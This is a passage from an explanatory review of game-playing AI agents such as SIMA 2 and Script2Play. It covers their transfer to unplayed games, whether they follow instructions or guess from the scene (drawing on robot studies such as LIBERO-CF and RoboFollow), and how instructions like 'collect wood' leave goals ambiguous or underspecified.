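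In the SIMA Team's tests in the ten training environments, SIMA 2 completed an average of 65% of the tasks, compared with 31% for SIMA and 71% for people (SiliconANGLE, 2025). SIMA's rate is lower than in its original report because the team had since made the tests harder. Many of them now consist of several instructions in a row, for example, and the agent passes only if it carries out every one. If the steps were independent, an agent that succeeds at 80% of single steps would complete a chain of four about 41% of the time.

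The tasks that the SIMA Team describe as held-out start from saved moments that do not appear in the training data, but the maps, menus and items are the same. Some of the instructions may be the same too, since "gather wood" is a natural thing to ask in both. The 65% therefore mostly shows that SIMA 2 can do familiar kinds of things from unfamiliar places. That is useful to players, because their sessions start in different places, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can follow kinds of requests it has never had.

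SIMA 2 came close to the performance of experienced players, but those players had to work within the agents' time limits, some as short as three seconds. They lost time because they were not paying attention at the start, because the connection to the game was slow, or because they could not work the controls as smoothly as the agent. They did better without the limits, so the comparison understates what they could do.

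It came closest in tasks such as using a machine, talking to a character or moving an object. The gap was wider in gathering resources and in combat.

STEVE-1 is a harsher example of how poorly an agent can do on new tasks in the same game. It did well on nearly all of the Minecraft tasks that its developers chose. But *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it completed only 5.0% of OpenHA, a separate set of Minecraft tasks that covers action in the world, crafting through menus and fighting. The score is low partly because OpenHA includes many menu tasks, of which STEVE-1 completed 3.2%, but it completed only 8.0% of the tasks in the open world.

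### SIMA in a game it had never played

To test transfer between games, Abi Raad and colleagues left out one environment at a time. For each environment, they compared three agents:

- a specialist, which had trained only on that environment;
- the main SIMA agent, which had trained on that environment and on many others;
- a held-out agent, which had trained on the others but not on that one.

They then divided each agent's success rate by the specialist's, so the specialist always scored 100%. If a specialist completed 20% of the tasks and another agent completed 30%, the other agent would score 150%.

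The main agent beat the specialist in every environment, by an average of 67%. Both had the same recordings of the game in which they were tested, so the difference came from what the main agent had learned elsewhere. This shows that practice in one game helps in another. The main agent had practised in all of these environments, so the 67% figure is not evidence that SIMA could play new games, although people often cite it that way.

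The held-out agents are the best test of how well instructions carry over to new games. According to the chart Google DeepMind published with the report, they averaged about 90% of the specialists' score without any practice in the game, while an agent that had never received instructions scored just above 30%.

The 90% is a rough figure, partly because the researchers trained only one copy of each held-out agent. It may also be too high. The held-out agents used the same vision networks as the main agent, and the team had trained those networks further on images from some of the games, in some cases including the "new" game in which the agent had never acted. The average also includes WorldLab, a research environment where held-out agents did especially well. Many of the tests there involve general skills, such as recognising an object by its colour, and WorldLab runs on the same engine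 as the team's other research environments.

Goat Simulator 3 is a cleaner test, because the team had not used its images to train the vision networks. The held-out agent still did about as well there as the specialist, so familiar images cannot explain all of the transfer.

Even where the two agents had similar scores, they generally succeeded at different tasks. The held-out agent was good at skills that many games share, such as going down a hill. It could also grab an object of a given colour, because colours are the same across games and most games use the left mouse button to grab things. The specialist was better at interactions specific to its own game and worse at the common skills, of which it had seen fewer examples. For example, one task in the SIMA Team's tests is to lick a tyre in Goat Simulator 3. An agent that has played only other games may understand the instruction but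 not know which key to press.

Relative scores also don't show how often the agents failed. *One Agent, Many Environments*, an account of SIMA from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the main agent completed 40% of the tasks in Goat Simulator 3. In No Man's Sky it completed 34%, compared with 60% for the players whose recordings had trained it. The main agent outperformed every specialist, so the specialist in Goat Simulator 3 probably completed fewer than 40% of the tasks, and the held-out agent did about as well as that specialist.

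### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

For SIMA 2, the SIMA Team chose two held-out games that differ in how much Gemini is likely to know about them. ASKA, a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village and gives its inhabitants jobs, became available only in June 2024, so Gemini had little chance to learn about it from the web. By contrast, people have been writing about Minecraft and filming it for years. The team used 50 Minecraft fighting, gathering and crafting tasks from MineDojo, a published set of tests, and ran each from 15 random starting configurations.

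In ASKA, SIMA generally managed only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up something right beside it. In MineDojo, it completed just two of the 50 types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50, and its overall success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA's in both games.

The figure of 26 out of 50 counts types of task, and a type can count as completed even if the agent fails from most of the 15 starting configurations, so the success rate could be well below half. SIMA completed only two of the 50 types in MineDojo, so its success rate there was at most 4%. If SIMA 2's rate was a little over 10 percentage points higher, it was probably in the teens, far below the 65% it achieved in its training games. SIMA 2's success rate was also low on a separate set of ASKA tasks. Before it had practised in the game, it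 succeeded at less than a quarter of them, as judged by Gemini.

An ASKA task, finding a campfire, shows how SIMA 2 improved on SIMA. SIMA had seen campfires in other games but had trouble recognising one in ASKA's graphics. SIMA 2 looked around, saw something bright in the distance, said it might be a campfire, and went to check. It then reported that it had found one. SIMA 2 could also read the text in menus it had never seen and choose the right button, which SIMA could not do.

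Gemini's knowledge of language may not explain all of these gains, because SIMA 2 also had a different set of training games, new kinds of training data and a stage of reinforcement learning. The SIMA Team did not test these changes separately on the held-out games. The results do suggest that knowing about a game is not enough, since the gains were of roughly the same order in Minecraft and ASKA, although Gemini presumably knows much more about Minecraft. The SIMA Team suspect that Minecraft's blocky appearance was one reason for SIMA's low score, and it may have held SIMA 2 back as well.

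The held-out game ASKA is also similar to Valheim, another Viking survival game, which SIMA 2 had trained on. In both games, the player gathers wood, crafts tools and puts up buildings. Most of the things a user might ask for in ASKA were therefore familiar to SIMA 2, although the menus, graphics and many of the rules were new.

To find out how hard the ASKA and MineDojo tests were, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts, these players completed about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 MineDojo tasks. The team conclude that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to these games. That seems fair for the first few minutes, but the team could use only first attempts because players worked out the rules and the layout of the world within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. SIMA 2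 improves in a new game only if someone trains it further, for example on its own attempts.

People and agents also failed for different reasons, so the SIMA Team warn against reading too much into the comparison. People tended to run out of time, whereas the agents explored badly. This matters to a player who wants help, because a slow helper will finish eventually, but one that looks for berries in the wrong place may never find any.

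### Stranger worlds

The SIMA Team also tried SIMA 2 in worlds less like its training games, but did not measure success rates there. In The Gunk, a story-driven game, the player cleans up slime with a handheld suction device. SIMA 2 played the first 15 to 20 minutes, up to a checkpoint called "Campsite", where the team stopped. It scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of slime. No training game had a device like this, but the screen displayed "ABSORB" and "HOLD", and the agent worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button.

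This is good evidence that an agent that can read may pick up a new control on the spot. It is weaker evidence that SIMA 2 could have played the opening alone, because a person's instructions told it what to do next throughout.

The other worlds came from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates a 3D environment from a description or an image while someone moves through it. The team created photorealistic city streets and landscapes, which looked nothing like most of the games and could not have appeared in any training data. SIMA 2 found its way to the places and objects that users named. But almost all of these tasks involved navigation, the skill that SIMA's held-out agents had also carried over most easily. SIMA 2 later practiced in the generated cities and improved in most of the generated landscapes as a result.

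The SIMA Team see these results as a step towards controlling robots. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and said that earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. He was open-minded but more guarded about robots, saying in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

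### What other agents carried over

Researchers have since tested several other agents in games they had not trained on, but "new game" means something different in each case.

ByteDance's agent Lumine learned to play Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game. Without further training, it then completed 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves and the whole first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours. SIMA 2's tasks in held-out games were all much shorter. The maps, characters and stories were new to Lumine, but the three games share an anime style and many conventions. They also display the next objective, so an agent can finish a chapter by following the game's own directions. The results are therefore a better test of endurance than of whether the agent will do what a particular person asks.

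Liu and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University and the gaming company Roblox, changed the game more and the skills less. Their agent, Script2Play, learned without any recordings of people. A language model wrote 41 small games for the Roblox platform and a scripted teacher for each. The teacher could read the exact position of every character and target from the game's internal state, but it had to act through the keyboard and mouse. Script2Play, which sees only the screen and the instruction, learned to copy the teachers. It trained on 150.3 hours of data, including 26.9 hours of Minecraft.

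Script2Play then played five games from OmniGameArena, which run on Unreal Engine 5, a game engine it had never encountered. It scored 0.640 on average, while the best agent trained on human play scored 0.361, even though that agent had learned from 1,600 hours of recordings. In ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, Script2Play earned an average reward of 12.92.

Game-TARS, another ByteDance agent, scored slightly higher in ViZDoom, at 14.54. It had not trained on ViZDoom either, but it is a much larger model and had learned from roughly 22,000 hours of play. It also reasons in words before some of its actions, which Script2Play does not do because it would take too long.

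Script2Play's results suggest that a modest amount of targeted practice can beat a great deal of ordinary play. However, the practice was partly targeted at the tests. Liu and colleagues chose which skills to teach by surveying popular games and the tasks in public benchmarks, then gave each skill a share of the training according to how often it came up. More than a third of the training data was combat and shooting in Roblox, so although Doom's engine, graphics and physics were new to the agent, it had already had plenty of practice at hitting moving targets. In addition, ViZDoom's reward measures how well the agent plays, as the scores of older games do, and doesn't depend on the instructions it was given.

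In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) built a game-playing agent that takes no instructions. They based it on a robot-control model and removed the part that processes language. They trained it on 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games, all showing the player's controller on screen. For testing, they chose tasks where the opening image makes it clear enough what to do.

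The test of NitroGen's transfer to a new game also allowed some practice. Researchers trained NitroGen on everything except one game, trained it further on a limited amount of play from that game, and compared it with an identical network trained only on that limited play. Across different amounts of play, the pretrained network did 10% better on average. With 30 hours of play, its advantage in one category of task reached 52%. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

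NitroGen shows that an agent can carry skills from one game to another without understanding language, because dodging, jumping and aiming work in much the same way in many games. When an agent that does take instructions succeeds in a new game, some of that success may also come from these shared skills. The clearest evidence that the instructions carried over comes from tasks that a player would not do unprompted, such as walking past a tree to find a campfire.

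### General models without game training

Because ordinary Gemini models completed at most 7% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training games, the SIMA Team concluded in 2025 that developers have to train explicitly for the ability to act in a game. A year later, that conclusion no longer looks safe. Liu and colleagues gave newer general models the same Minecraft tasks from OpenHA as the specially trained agents. The figures are success rates in per cent:

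| | In the world | Menus | Combat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80.7 | 96.0 | 71.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 84.9 | 69.4 | 74.3 |
| Script2Play | 63.9 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 | 53.1 | 68.9 |
| Game-TARS (larger version) | 72.0 | 55.4 | 66.1 | 64.5 |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Two of the three general models beat every trained agent on average, even with a setting that limited their reasoning. They led by the most in menus, where reading and knowledge of Minecraft's recipes matter most. Script2Play scored highest in combat, but its margin of error is wide enough that Gemini 4 Argon may be just as good.

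These rates come from different tests, so they do not show that general models have improved from 7% to 83%. SIMA 2's training games include several much less famous than Minecraft, and the SIMA Team's tests have strict time limits. Minecraft is also a poor test of whether a general model can handle something new. Developers do not publish a full list of such a model's training data, which very likely includes a great deal about Minecraft. For Script2Play and Game-TARS, which were trained on Minecraft play, OpenHA tests new situations in a familiar game.

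On the less familiar games of OmniGameArena, Script2Play scored 0.640, while the best general model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.473. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is older than the models in the table, though, so the result is little evidence of what the current ones can do. The games also paused while the agents were deciding. This helps general models more than Script2Play, because they may need several seconds to decide and Script2Play makes a decision every fifth of a second.

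### Where transfer is still weak

The SIMA Team single out combat as a skill SIMA 2 still struggles with, even in games it has trained on. Hunting a deer in Valheim typically means crouching, approaching from downwind and then attacking quickly. If the deer gets away, the agent has to chase it and make split-second decisions. People did much better at combat when they had more time, so the short time limits account for some of the difficulty. Script2Play's results suggest that the rest may be largely due to too little practice, since its training included many hours of fighting and combat became its best category in Minecraft.

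Long tasks are a harder problem to solve. The SIMA Team acknowledge that SIMA 2 has trouble with tasks that require many steps of reasoning and repeated checks on whether it has reached its goal. Most tests in this field are too short to reveal this problem, and in The Gunk a person supplied the next step. Lumine played for hours, but it followed a path set by the game. An agent asked to build a village in ASKA would have no such path and would have to decide for itself what to gather, in what order and when to stop.

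Limited memory makes this harder. In its announcement of SIMA 2, the SIMA Team explains that the agent can use only a short stretch of its recent history, because using more would make it respond too slowly. It therefore tends to follow the latest instruction and lose track of earlier ones. In one demonstration, a user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". The agent followed this rule through a series of instructions, but only with the help of a larger Gemini model that kept a running summary. If a player in Valheim says at the start of a session that their house is off limits and asks for wood half an hour later, SIMA 2 on its own may no longer have access to the warning.

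Google DeepMind has chosen a much larger game to study these problems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio* reports that the company is buying a minority share in the developer of EVE Online, a space game that many people play in one shared world. Google DeepMind runs an offline copy of the game on its own server to study long-term planning, memory and continuous learning. The Decoder gives no results and does not mention whether the models will take instructions in words.

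## Is the agent following the words or guessing from the scene?

Suppose a kitchen in a game contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, and an agent cuts the carrot on the board after a tester tells it to. Abi Raad and colleagues, who give this example in their report on SIMA, point out that the agent could have worked out the task from the objects alone. It might have cut the carrot even if the tester had said nothing or had asked it to put the carrot away.

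An agent takes a visual shortcut when it chooses an action because the scene suggests it, whatever the instruction says. The shortcut does no harm when the scene and the instruction agree, so a player notices it only when they ask for something the scene doesn't suggest. For example, a player who asks for stone in a Valheim forest may get wood.

### Why copying people invites guessing

If every recording with a knife, a board and a carrot comes with the instruction to cut the carrot, an agent that ignores the instruction predicts what people did just as well as one that uses it, so behavioural cloning does not favour either agent.

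A small invented example shows how much the words can be worth. At one spot in the recordings, 90% of players chop the tree in front of them and 10% walk on to the river, and the instruction always says which. An agent that ignores the instruction can do no better than give chopping a probability of 0.9 and walking a probability of 0.1. Its average loss, again using −log of these probabilities, is

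0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325.

An agent can bring the loss close to zero by using the instruction, so training pushes it to do so. If only 1% of players walk on, ignoring the instruction adds just 0.056 to the loss, and if no players walk on, it adds nothing.

In general, the most that instructions can reduce the average loss is

I(a;g|o) = H(a|o) − H(a|o,g).

H(a|o) is the uncertainty about the person's action given only the screen, and H(a|o,g) is the uncertainty given both the screen and the instruction. The difference is at most H(g|o), the uncertainty about the instruction given only the screen. If the screen always reveals the instruction, H(g|o) is zero and the agent cannot learn from the recordings to use the words.

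This is a form of goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, the two possible goals were "get the coin" and "go right". Here they are "do what the instruction says" and "do what people usually do in a scene like this", and both may fit the recordings. An agent that has learned the second goal can act skilfully and still do the wrong thing when the two differ. It ignores the instruction even though, unlike the CoinRun agent, it is told the right goal at every step.

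Agents trained by imitation can also suffer from a broader problem called causal confusion. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes it as a failure to learn the cause-and-effect relationship between observations and actions. For example, a player who is swinging an axe will probably still be swinging it a fraction of a second later. An agent that sees the axe in mid-swing can therefore predict the next action well without connecting it to the tree or the request, and it may not learn when to start or stop. The paper's agent, which learned only by imitation, came fifth of the ten finalists in a Minecraft competition with 40 participants, but a good result does not rule out causal confusion.

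Larger models and more recordings may help. *Game2Player* (2026), a paper about visual game agents, cites work on an open game-playing model by Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) titled *Scaling behavior cloning improves causal reasoning*. For instructions, though, the calculation above suggests a limit, because more recordings help most if they show people doing things that the scene did not prompt. Another thousand hours of players chopping whatever tree is in front of them would teach the agent very little about the word "river".

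### How SIMA's testers checked

The most direct check is to start the agent from the same saved point several times and change only the instruction. An agent that guesses from the scene will do much the same thing each time, so it will fail most of the instructions. Abi Raad and colleagues recommend testing several instructions from one starting state where possible.

The research environments also contain distractors, which are objects that the instruction does not ask for. If the agent interacts with one, the attempt fails immediately, so the agent can't succeed by trying every object in turn. The people who judged videos of the commercial games similarly failed an agent that did something irrelevant before completing the task.

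The tests that interrupt the agent with a second instruction also help show whether it is following the words, because an agent that is guessing from the scene, or just continuing what it was doing, will not switch.

To measure how easy their tasks were to guess, the researchers also trained and tested the same kind of agent without instructions. The score of this no-language baseline shows how far an agent can get by plausible behaviour alone.

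SIMA succeeded 34% of the time on a set of No Man's Sky tasks, compared with 11% for the no-language baseline and 60% for experienced players. The tasks ranged from "walk forward" to using a visor to identify new animals. The players' score is low partly because the judging was strict. When told to recharge the mining beam, for example, some players failed because they opened the starship's menu first.

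The baseline also did poorly elsewhere, and even the held-out agents beat it in almost every environment. So SIMA was using the words, and the tasks were reasonably hard to guess from the scene.

The comparison does not show how consistently SIMA used its instructions. An agent that followed the instruction half the time, and otherwise did whatever the scene suggested, could have beaten the baseline comfortably. We also can't use the 11% to estimate how many of SIMA's own successes were guesses, because it comes from a different agent.

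SIMA's weaker performance without classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the instruction makes, suggests that the words sometimes had too little influence.

### A skilled player with and without instructions

*CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) made a similar comparison in Crafter, a simple 2D survival game with a chain of tools much like Minecraft's. It rebuilt the STEVE-1 method there, using an agent called C-VPT that plays without instructions and adding instructions to it to make C-Steve-1.

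Left alone for a whole game, C-VPT gathers almost every material and makes almost every tool. It scored 97.68 out of 100 on a measure that combines its success rates for 22 achievements. If a tester asked for a wooden pickaxe and waited long enough, C-VPT would probably make one even if it never received the request.

The researchers therefore allowed only 10 steps for each task. C-Steve-1 succeeded 87.8% of the time on average across six tasks, such as placing a furnace or making a stone sword, and did far better than C-VPT. A short time limit is an easy way to distinguish following an instruction from eventually doing the task anyway. But it can also fail an agent that understood the request and was slow, as happened to the human players in SIMA 2's tests.

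Park and colleagues also changed the training to make the instruction count for more. They gave each recorded step a weight proportional to

−log π(a|o),

up to a fixed limit. This is the loss of an agent that sees only the game and not the goal. If the scene alone makes the person's action 90% likely, the step gets a weight of 0.105 before rescaling. If it makes the action only 10% likely, the weight is 2.303, about 22 times as much. In the earlier example, the few players who walk past the tree would count for far more than the many who chop it.

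On a slightly different set of six tasks, this raised average success from 84.0% to 91.2%. All of the improvement came from placing a crafting table, where success rose from 56% to 83%, and making a wooden pickaxe, where it rose from 72% to 98%. Success fell slightly on three other tasks.

Much of C-Steve-1's success also comes from feeding the goal into the network just before it chooses an action, instead of earlier as in STEVE-1. With the earlier position, C-Steve-1 averaged only 58.2%.

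### Robots that repeat a familiar task

Some of the most careful tests of 2026 come from robotics and self-driving cars. Most of the systems tested are vision-language-action models, like SIMA 2, and learned largely from recorded demonstrations. Researchers can reset a simulated robot to exactly the same scene and change only the words, which is hard to do in a commercial game.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They tested three models that normally complete more than 94% of the tasks. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed 69.1% without instructions.

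In one part of LIBERO, however, all the tasks share the same scene, so only the words identify the task. None of the three models completed more than 10.2% of these tasks without instructions. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports the same pattern for another robot model, which completed 8.8% of them without language input.

Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, which has 50 new tasks based on the familiar scenes. The "CF" stands for "counterfactual". A new task might involve an object that had only been part of the background in training. For each attempt, the researchers recorded whether the arm completed the new task and whether it completed the scene's original training task instead. The figures are success rates in per cent:

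| Model | LIBERO, with instructions | LIBERO, without instructions | LIBERO-CF, did the new task | LIBERO-CF, did the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The last column is the most informative because it shows that these robots often completed a different task from start to finish, whereas a robot that could not understand the new instructions might freeze or fumble. This behaviour is consistent with goal misgeneralisation, but not every failure qualifies. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent still have the abilities it needs, and some of the new tasks involve unfamiliar objects that the arm may not have been able to handle.

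Fang and colleagues removed the training-task objects from one group of scenes and gave the same instructions, to see how much those objects had contributed to the failures. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, so the arms could already do many of the tasks they had failed when the objects were present.

The table also shows a weakness of testing a trained agent by removing its instructions. π0 did poorly without them, which might suggest that it relied on them, but when given a new instruction, it still did the old task 45% of the time. An empty instruction may be unfamiliar enough to disrupt a model that would otherwise have repeated a familiar task. SIMA's baseline avoids this problem because it was also trained without instructions.

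Fang and colleagues' remedy is a version of classifier-free guidance for robot movements. It worked best when a second network, trained without language, predicted the movement the robot would make without an instruction. This reduced how often π0.5 did the training task from 60.9% to 36.2% and raised its success at the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%, but the robot still failed almost four times out of five. OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

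The researchers also tried training a single network with the instruction randomly hidden, as Lifshitz and colleagues did for STEVE-1. This made performance much worse, with π0.5's success rate in one group of tasks falling from 24.4% to 3.7%, apparently because the network learned to rely on the instruction even less.

A few extra demonstrations helped more. In an experiment with a real robot arm, the researchers provided 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene, and zero, one or two of each alternative. These are the total successes over four alternative tasks, with 10 attempts at each:

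| Demonstrations of each alternative | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The numbers are small, and one task got slightly worse with the second demonstration. But they fit the CoinRun result, where moving the coin in 2% of the levels made a large difference. A few examples can have a large effect if they distinguish between the rival goals.

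### When words are only labels

LIBERO's scenes gave the robots little reason to use the instructions. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, designed simulated scenes that gave them a strong one. They measure this reason by "scene entropy", the average uncertainty about the task for someone who knows only the starting scene:

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s),

where s is a starting scene and t is a task. It plays the same role as H(g|o) above. A scene with only one task contributes 0 bits, and a scene with 16 equally common tasks contributes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. LIBERO averages 0.880 bits by this measure. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in only six kinds of starting scene and averages 3.782 bits.

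The researchers tested nine models under four conditions. The first matched the training. In the second, the instructions stayed the same but the objects swapped places. In the third, the objects stayed where they were but the instructions combined familiar words in new ways. The fourth changed both. The researchers scored whether the robot chose the right object or action separately from whether it carried out the movement, so a clumsy grasp did not count as a misunderstanding.

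One group of scenes tested phrases such as "to the left of". Under training conditions, π0.5 scored 99.1% for choosing correctly with instructions and 16.0% without them, so it clearly depended on the words. But when the objects swapped places, its score fell to 45.5%, a weakness that simply removing the instructions would not have revealed. The older π0 fell from 98.2% to zero when the objects swapped places.

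Guo and colleagues conclude that the models treat instructions as shallow labels for tasks. A robot may learn that one sentence goes with reaching to one spot on the table. It then uses the sentence to choose where to reach, but it has not connected the words with the objects. A game agent could do the same if "collect wood" had always gone with running to the river. To detect this, a tester has to change the scene as well as the words.

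A better vision-language model did not solve the problem. After robot training, the one inside π0.5 correctly answered only 3 of 20 questions about objects, colours and positions. Guo and colleagues built another robot on a stronger model that could answer 19 of the 20. But when the objects changed places, that robot scored 6.3% for choosing correctly, compared with 75.7% for π0.5 after the same kind of training. A model can identify what is in a picture without its actions depending on that information. This is a reason for caution about SIMA 2, whose language ability comes from Gemini.

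Training π0.5 on five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised its score in the fourth condition from 41.5% to 53.0%. Its score barely changed in the third condition, where the words came in new combinations.

Even mild classifier-free guidance reduced π0.5's score under training conditions from 93.6% to 55.9%. Guo and colleagues suggest that guidance works when a model has one clear default behavior without instructions, because comparing its predictions with and without instructions then isolates the effect of the words. When the scene allows 16 tasks, the model without instructions can only guess among them, and the comparison is mostly noise. This could explain why guidance helped STEVE-1, which tended to fall back on what VPT would have done without instructions.

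### Which object to pick up, and whether to pick up anything

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *InstructMove*. Their scenes always contain several objects that the robot could plausibly pick up, only one of which fits the instruction. They trained π0.5 on such scenes and then ran it in 100 fixed scenes, each with six objects of different kinds and five different instructions.

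The arm reached the original target 74% of the time when the instruction named it, and reached a different visible object 72% of the time when the instruction named that object instead. Choosing at random would have found the right object about one time in six, so the instruction was affecting which object the arm reached. The arm did almost as well with kinds of object that had not appeared in training. This may be partly because the objects' positions varied across training scenes, which makes it hard to learn one fixed movement for each sentence.

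Three other instructions gave the robot no definite target: the word "object", an empty instruction, and the name of something that was not there. With each of them, the arm reached for something at least 99% of the time and lifted something about two-thirds of the time. The instruction affected which object the robot picked up, but had little effect on whether it picked one up. Testing only with objects that are present would not reveal this.

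Phrases about position were also much harder than names. In another test, on a different robot, two objects of the same kind stood on the table and the instruction identified one by its position, such as behind a third object. π0.5 reached the correct one 46% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

If a player in Valheim asks for raspberries where none grow, an agent with the robot's habit might pick up a branch. A good helper would search for some or say that it could not find any. SIMA 2's training examples of doing nothing don't cover this case, because they teach it to stay still after a task is done.

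*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to models that drive cars. It runs the same traffic scene twice with incompatible instructions, such as turning left and going straight on, and counts the pair as a success only if the car obeys both. A car that always turns left would obey half of these instructions but complete none of the pairs. In the main simulator, for 93.2% of successful runs, the car failed the same scene when given the other instruction. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, one model never crashed or left the road, yet completed no pairs.

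### How far this applies to game agents

Game agents should do better than the robots in LIBERO-CF, which had practised only a few tasks in each scene. In a large game, a player can do dozens of things from the same spot, so an agent trained on good recordings should learn to rely more on the words. SIMA's setter-solver recordings and SIMA 2's reinforcement learning should also discourage guessing, at least if similar scenes come with different tasks.

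Other features of games, however, make guessing easier. Designers place enemies, paths and objective markers so that players will know what to do next. Players tend to follow these cues in free play, which supplied much of SIMA's data. RoboFollow's results also suggest that a strong language model is not enough to make actions depend on the right words. The robot studies therefore provide little evidence of how often a game agent guesses, but they show how a high success rate can hide guessing.

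SIMA's 2024 comparison appears to be the only published test of this kind on an agent that plays many games. Current agents seem to have no equivalent, though this is hard to confirm. SIMA 2's demonstrations offer some evidence that it follows the words. In one, a user told it to do the opposite of each instruction, so it could not have succeeded just by doing what the scene suggested. But this was a selected example with no success rate, and a larger Gemini model was helping.

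A proper test would also need more than crude changes to the wording. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that robot models were often insensitive to language, but it acknowledges that its prompts were very basic, made by negating the instruction, removing it or swapping it for another. It recommends longer instructions that involve several objects and actions.

In Valheim, a tester could choose saved points where wood, stone and raspberries are all within reach, ask for each in turn, and give credit only if the agent collects the right one every time. Repeating this with the three in different positions would show whether the agent had only learned where to run. The tester could then give an empty instruction, and also ask for something that isn't there. SIMA's testers already had much of what these tests need, including saved games and software that reads the screen.

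## Where does an instruction leave the goal open?

An agent that uses every word of its instruction still has to decide things the words don't settle. For example, SIMA was tested in Valheim on the simple instruction "Collect wood". The agent could chop down a tree, pick up fallen branches, take logs from a chest or dismantle a wall of the player's house, which would give back its wood. It could gather ordinary wood or one of the rarer kinds needed for better tools and furniture. It could stop after one log or carry on until nightfall. All of these fit the instruction, but the player would be happy with only some of them.

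An instruction is ambiguous if it has several readings, and underspecified if it omits something the speaker cares about. "Collect wood" is ambiguous if "wood" can mean either the ordinary kind or any kind. It is also underspecified because it doesn't mention a house that the speaker wants protected. A careful listener may notice that "wood" has two readings, but nothing in the instruction hints at the house.

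### Four kinds of gap

| Kind of gap | What "collect wood" leaves open | A result the player may not want |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Which wood, and from where | Logs from the player's own chest |
| Manner | By what means | A long search for branches by an agent that has an axe |
| Unstated constraints | What the agent must not damage or use up | A tree felled onto the roof |
| Stopping point | How much is enough | A single log |

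The kinds overlap. Taking wood from the house, for example, is both a wrong choice of source and a broken constraint.

Most gaps in an instruction do no harm. For example, a player doesn't care which of two identical trees the agent chops. A gap matters only when the instruction allows a result that the player would reject. The agent still has to do something, and its training determines what it does. An agent that learned by copying people will tend to do what players usually did after similar instructions. This is often sensible, since players rarely tear down their own houses for wood and the agent is therefore unlikely to do so either.

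Copying works less well when players want different things. Let P(w|o,g) be the probability that the speaker's wish is w, given the screen o and the instruction g. The highest success rate that any agent can reach from the screen and the instruction alone is

max over τ of Σ_w P(w|o,g) · A(τ,w),

where τ is a course of play and A(τ,w) is 1 if that play satisfies the wish and 0 if it doesn't. If six players in ten want a few logs at once, the other four want enough for a hut, and neither group would accept what the other wants, the limit is 60%. Better training cannot raise it. The agent would need more information, such as what the player was doing earlier or the answer to a question.

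### Which object does the speaker mean?

Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, tested whether models can recognise an ambiguous instruction. Each model received a 3D scene and an instruction, and had to decide whether the instruction had a single clear meaning in that scene.

The researchers distinguish two classes of ambiguity. In referential ambiguity, the agent cannot tell which object the speaker means. Several objects may fit the noun ("the cup"), the adjective may be vague ("the large chair"), or a phrase such as "to the left of" may depend on where someone is standing. In execution ambiguity, the agent can identify the object but cannot tell what to do with it. "Deal with the cup" could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away.

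These two classes cover reference and part of manner, but not unstated constraints or the stopping point. An instruction can therefore be unambiguous by this definition and still omit what the speaker cares about most. For example, "Pick up the backpack" is unambiguous if the room contains one backpack, even if the backpack is open and the owner wants nothing to fall out.

The test set, Ambi3D, has 22,081 instructions for 703 indoor scenes, and just over half are ambiguous. Three trained annotators judged each instruction, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. Some of the clear instructions look ambiguous at first, such as one that mentions "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs.

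Ten existing models, with no training on this task, correctly judged whether an instruction was ambiguous between 47.7% and 64.2% of the time. A model that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 52.5%. Several models gave nearly the same answer every time. Robin3D recognised 94.0% of the clear instructions but only 7.0% of those in which several objects fitted the noun, so an agent that relied on it would guess without realising it. LLaVA-Video had the opposite bias, catching at least 88% of each type of ambiguity but judging only 20.5% of the clear instructions to be clear. An agent that relied on it would query most instructions, even clear ones.

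Ding and colleagues' own system, AmbiVer, collects a picture of each object that might fit, along with a map of the room seen from above, and passes them to a vision-language model for a decision. This raised accuracy to 66.2%. Without any images, the same system scored 54.0%, barely better than chance, because the ambiguity usually depends on the scene. For example, "the cup" is clear in a room with only one cup.

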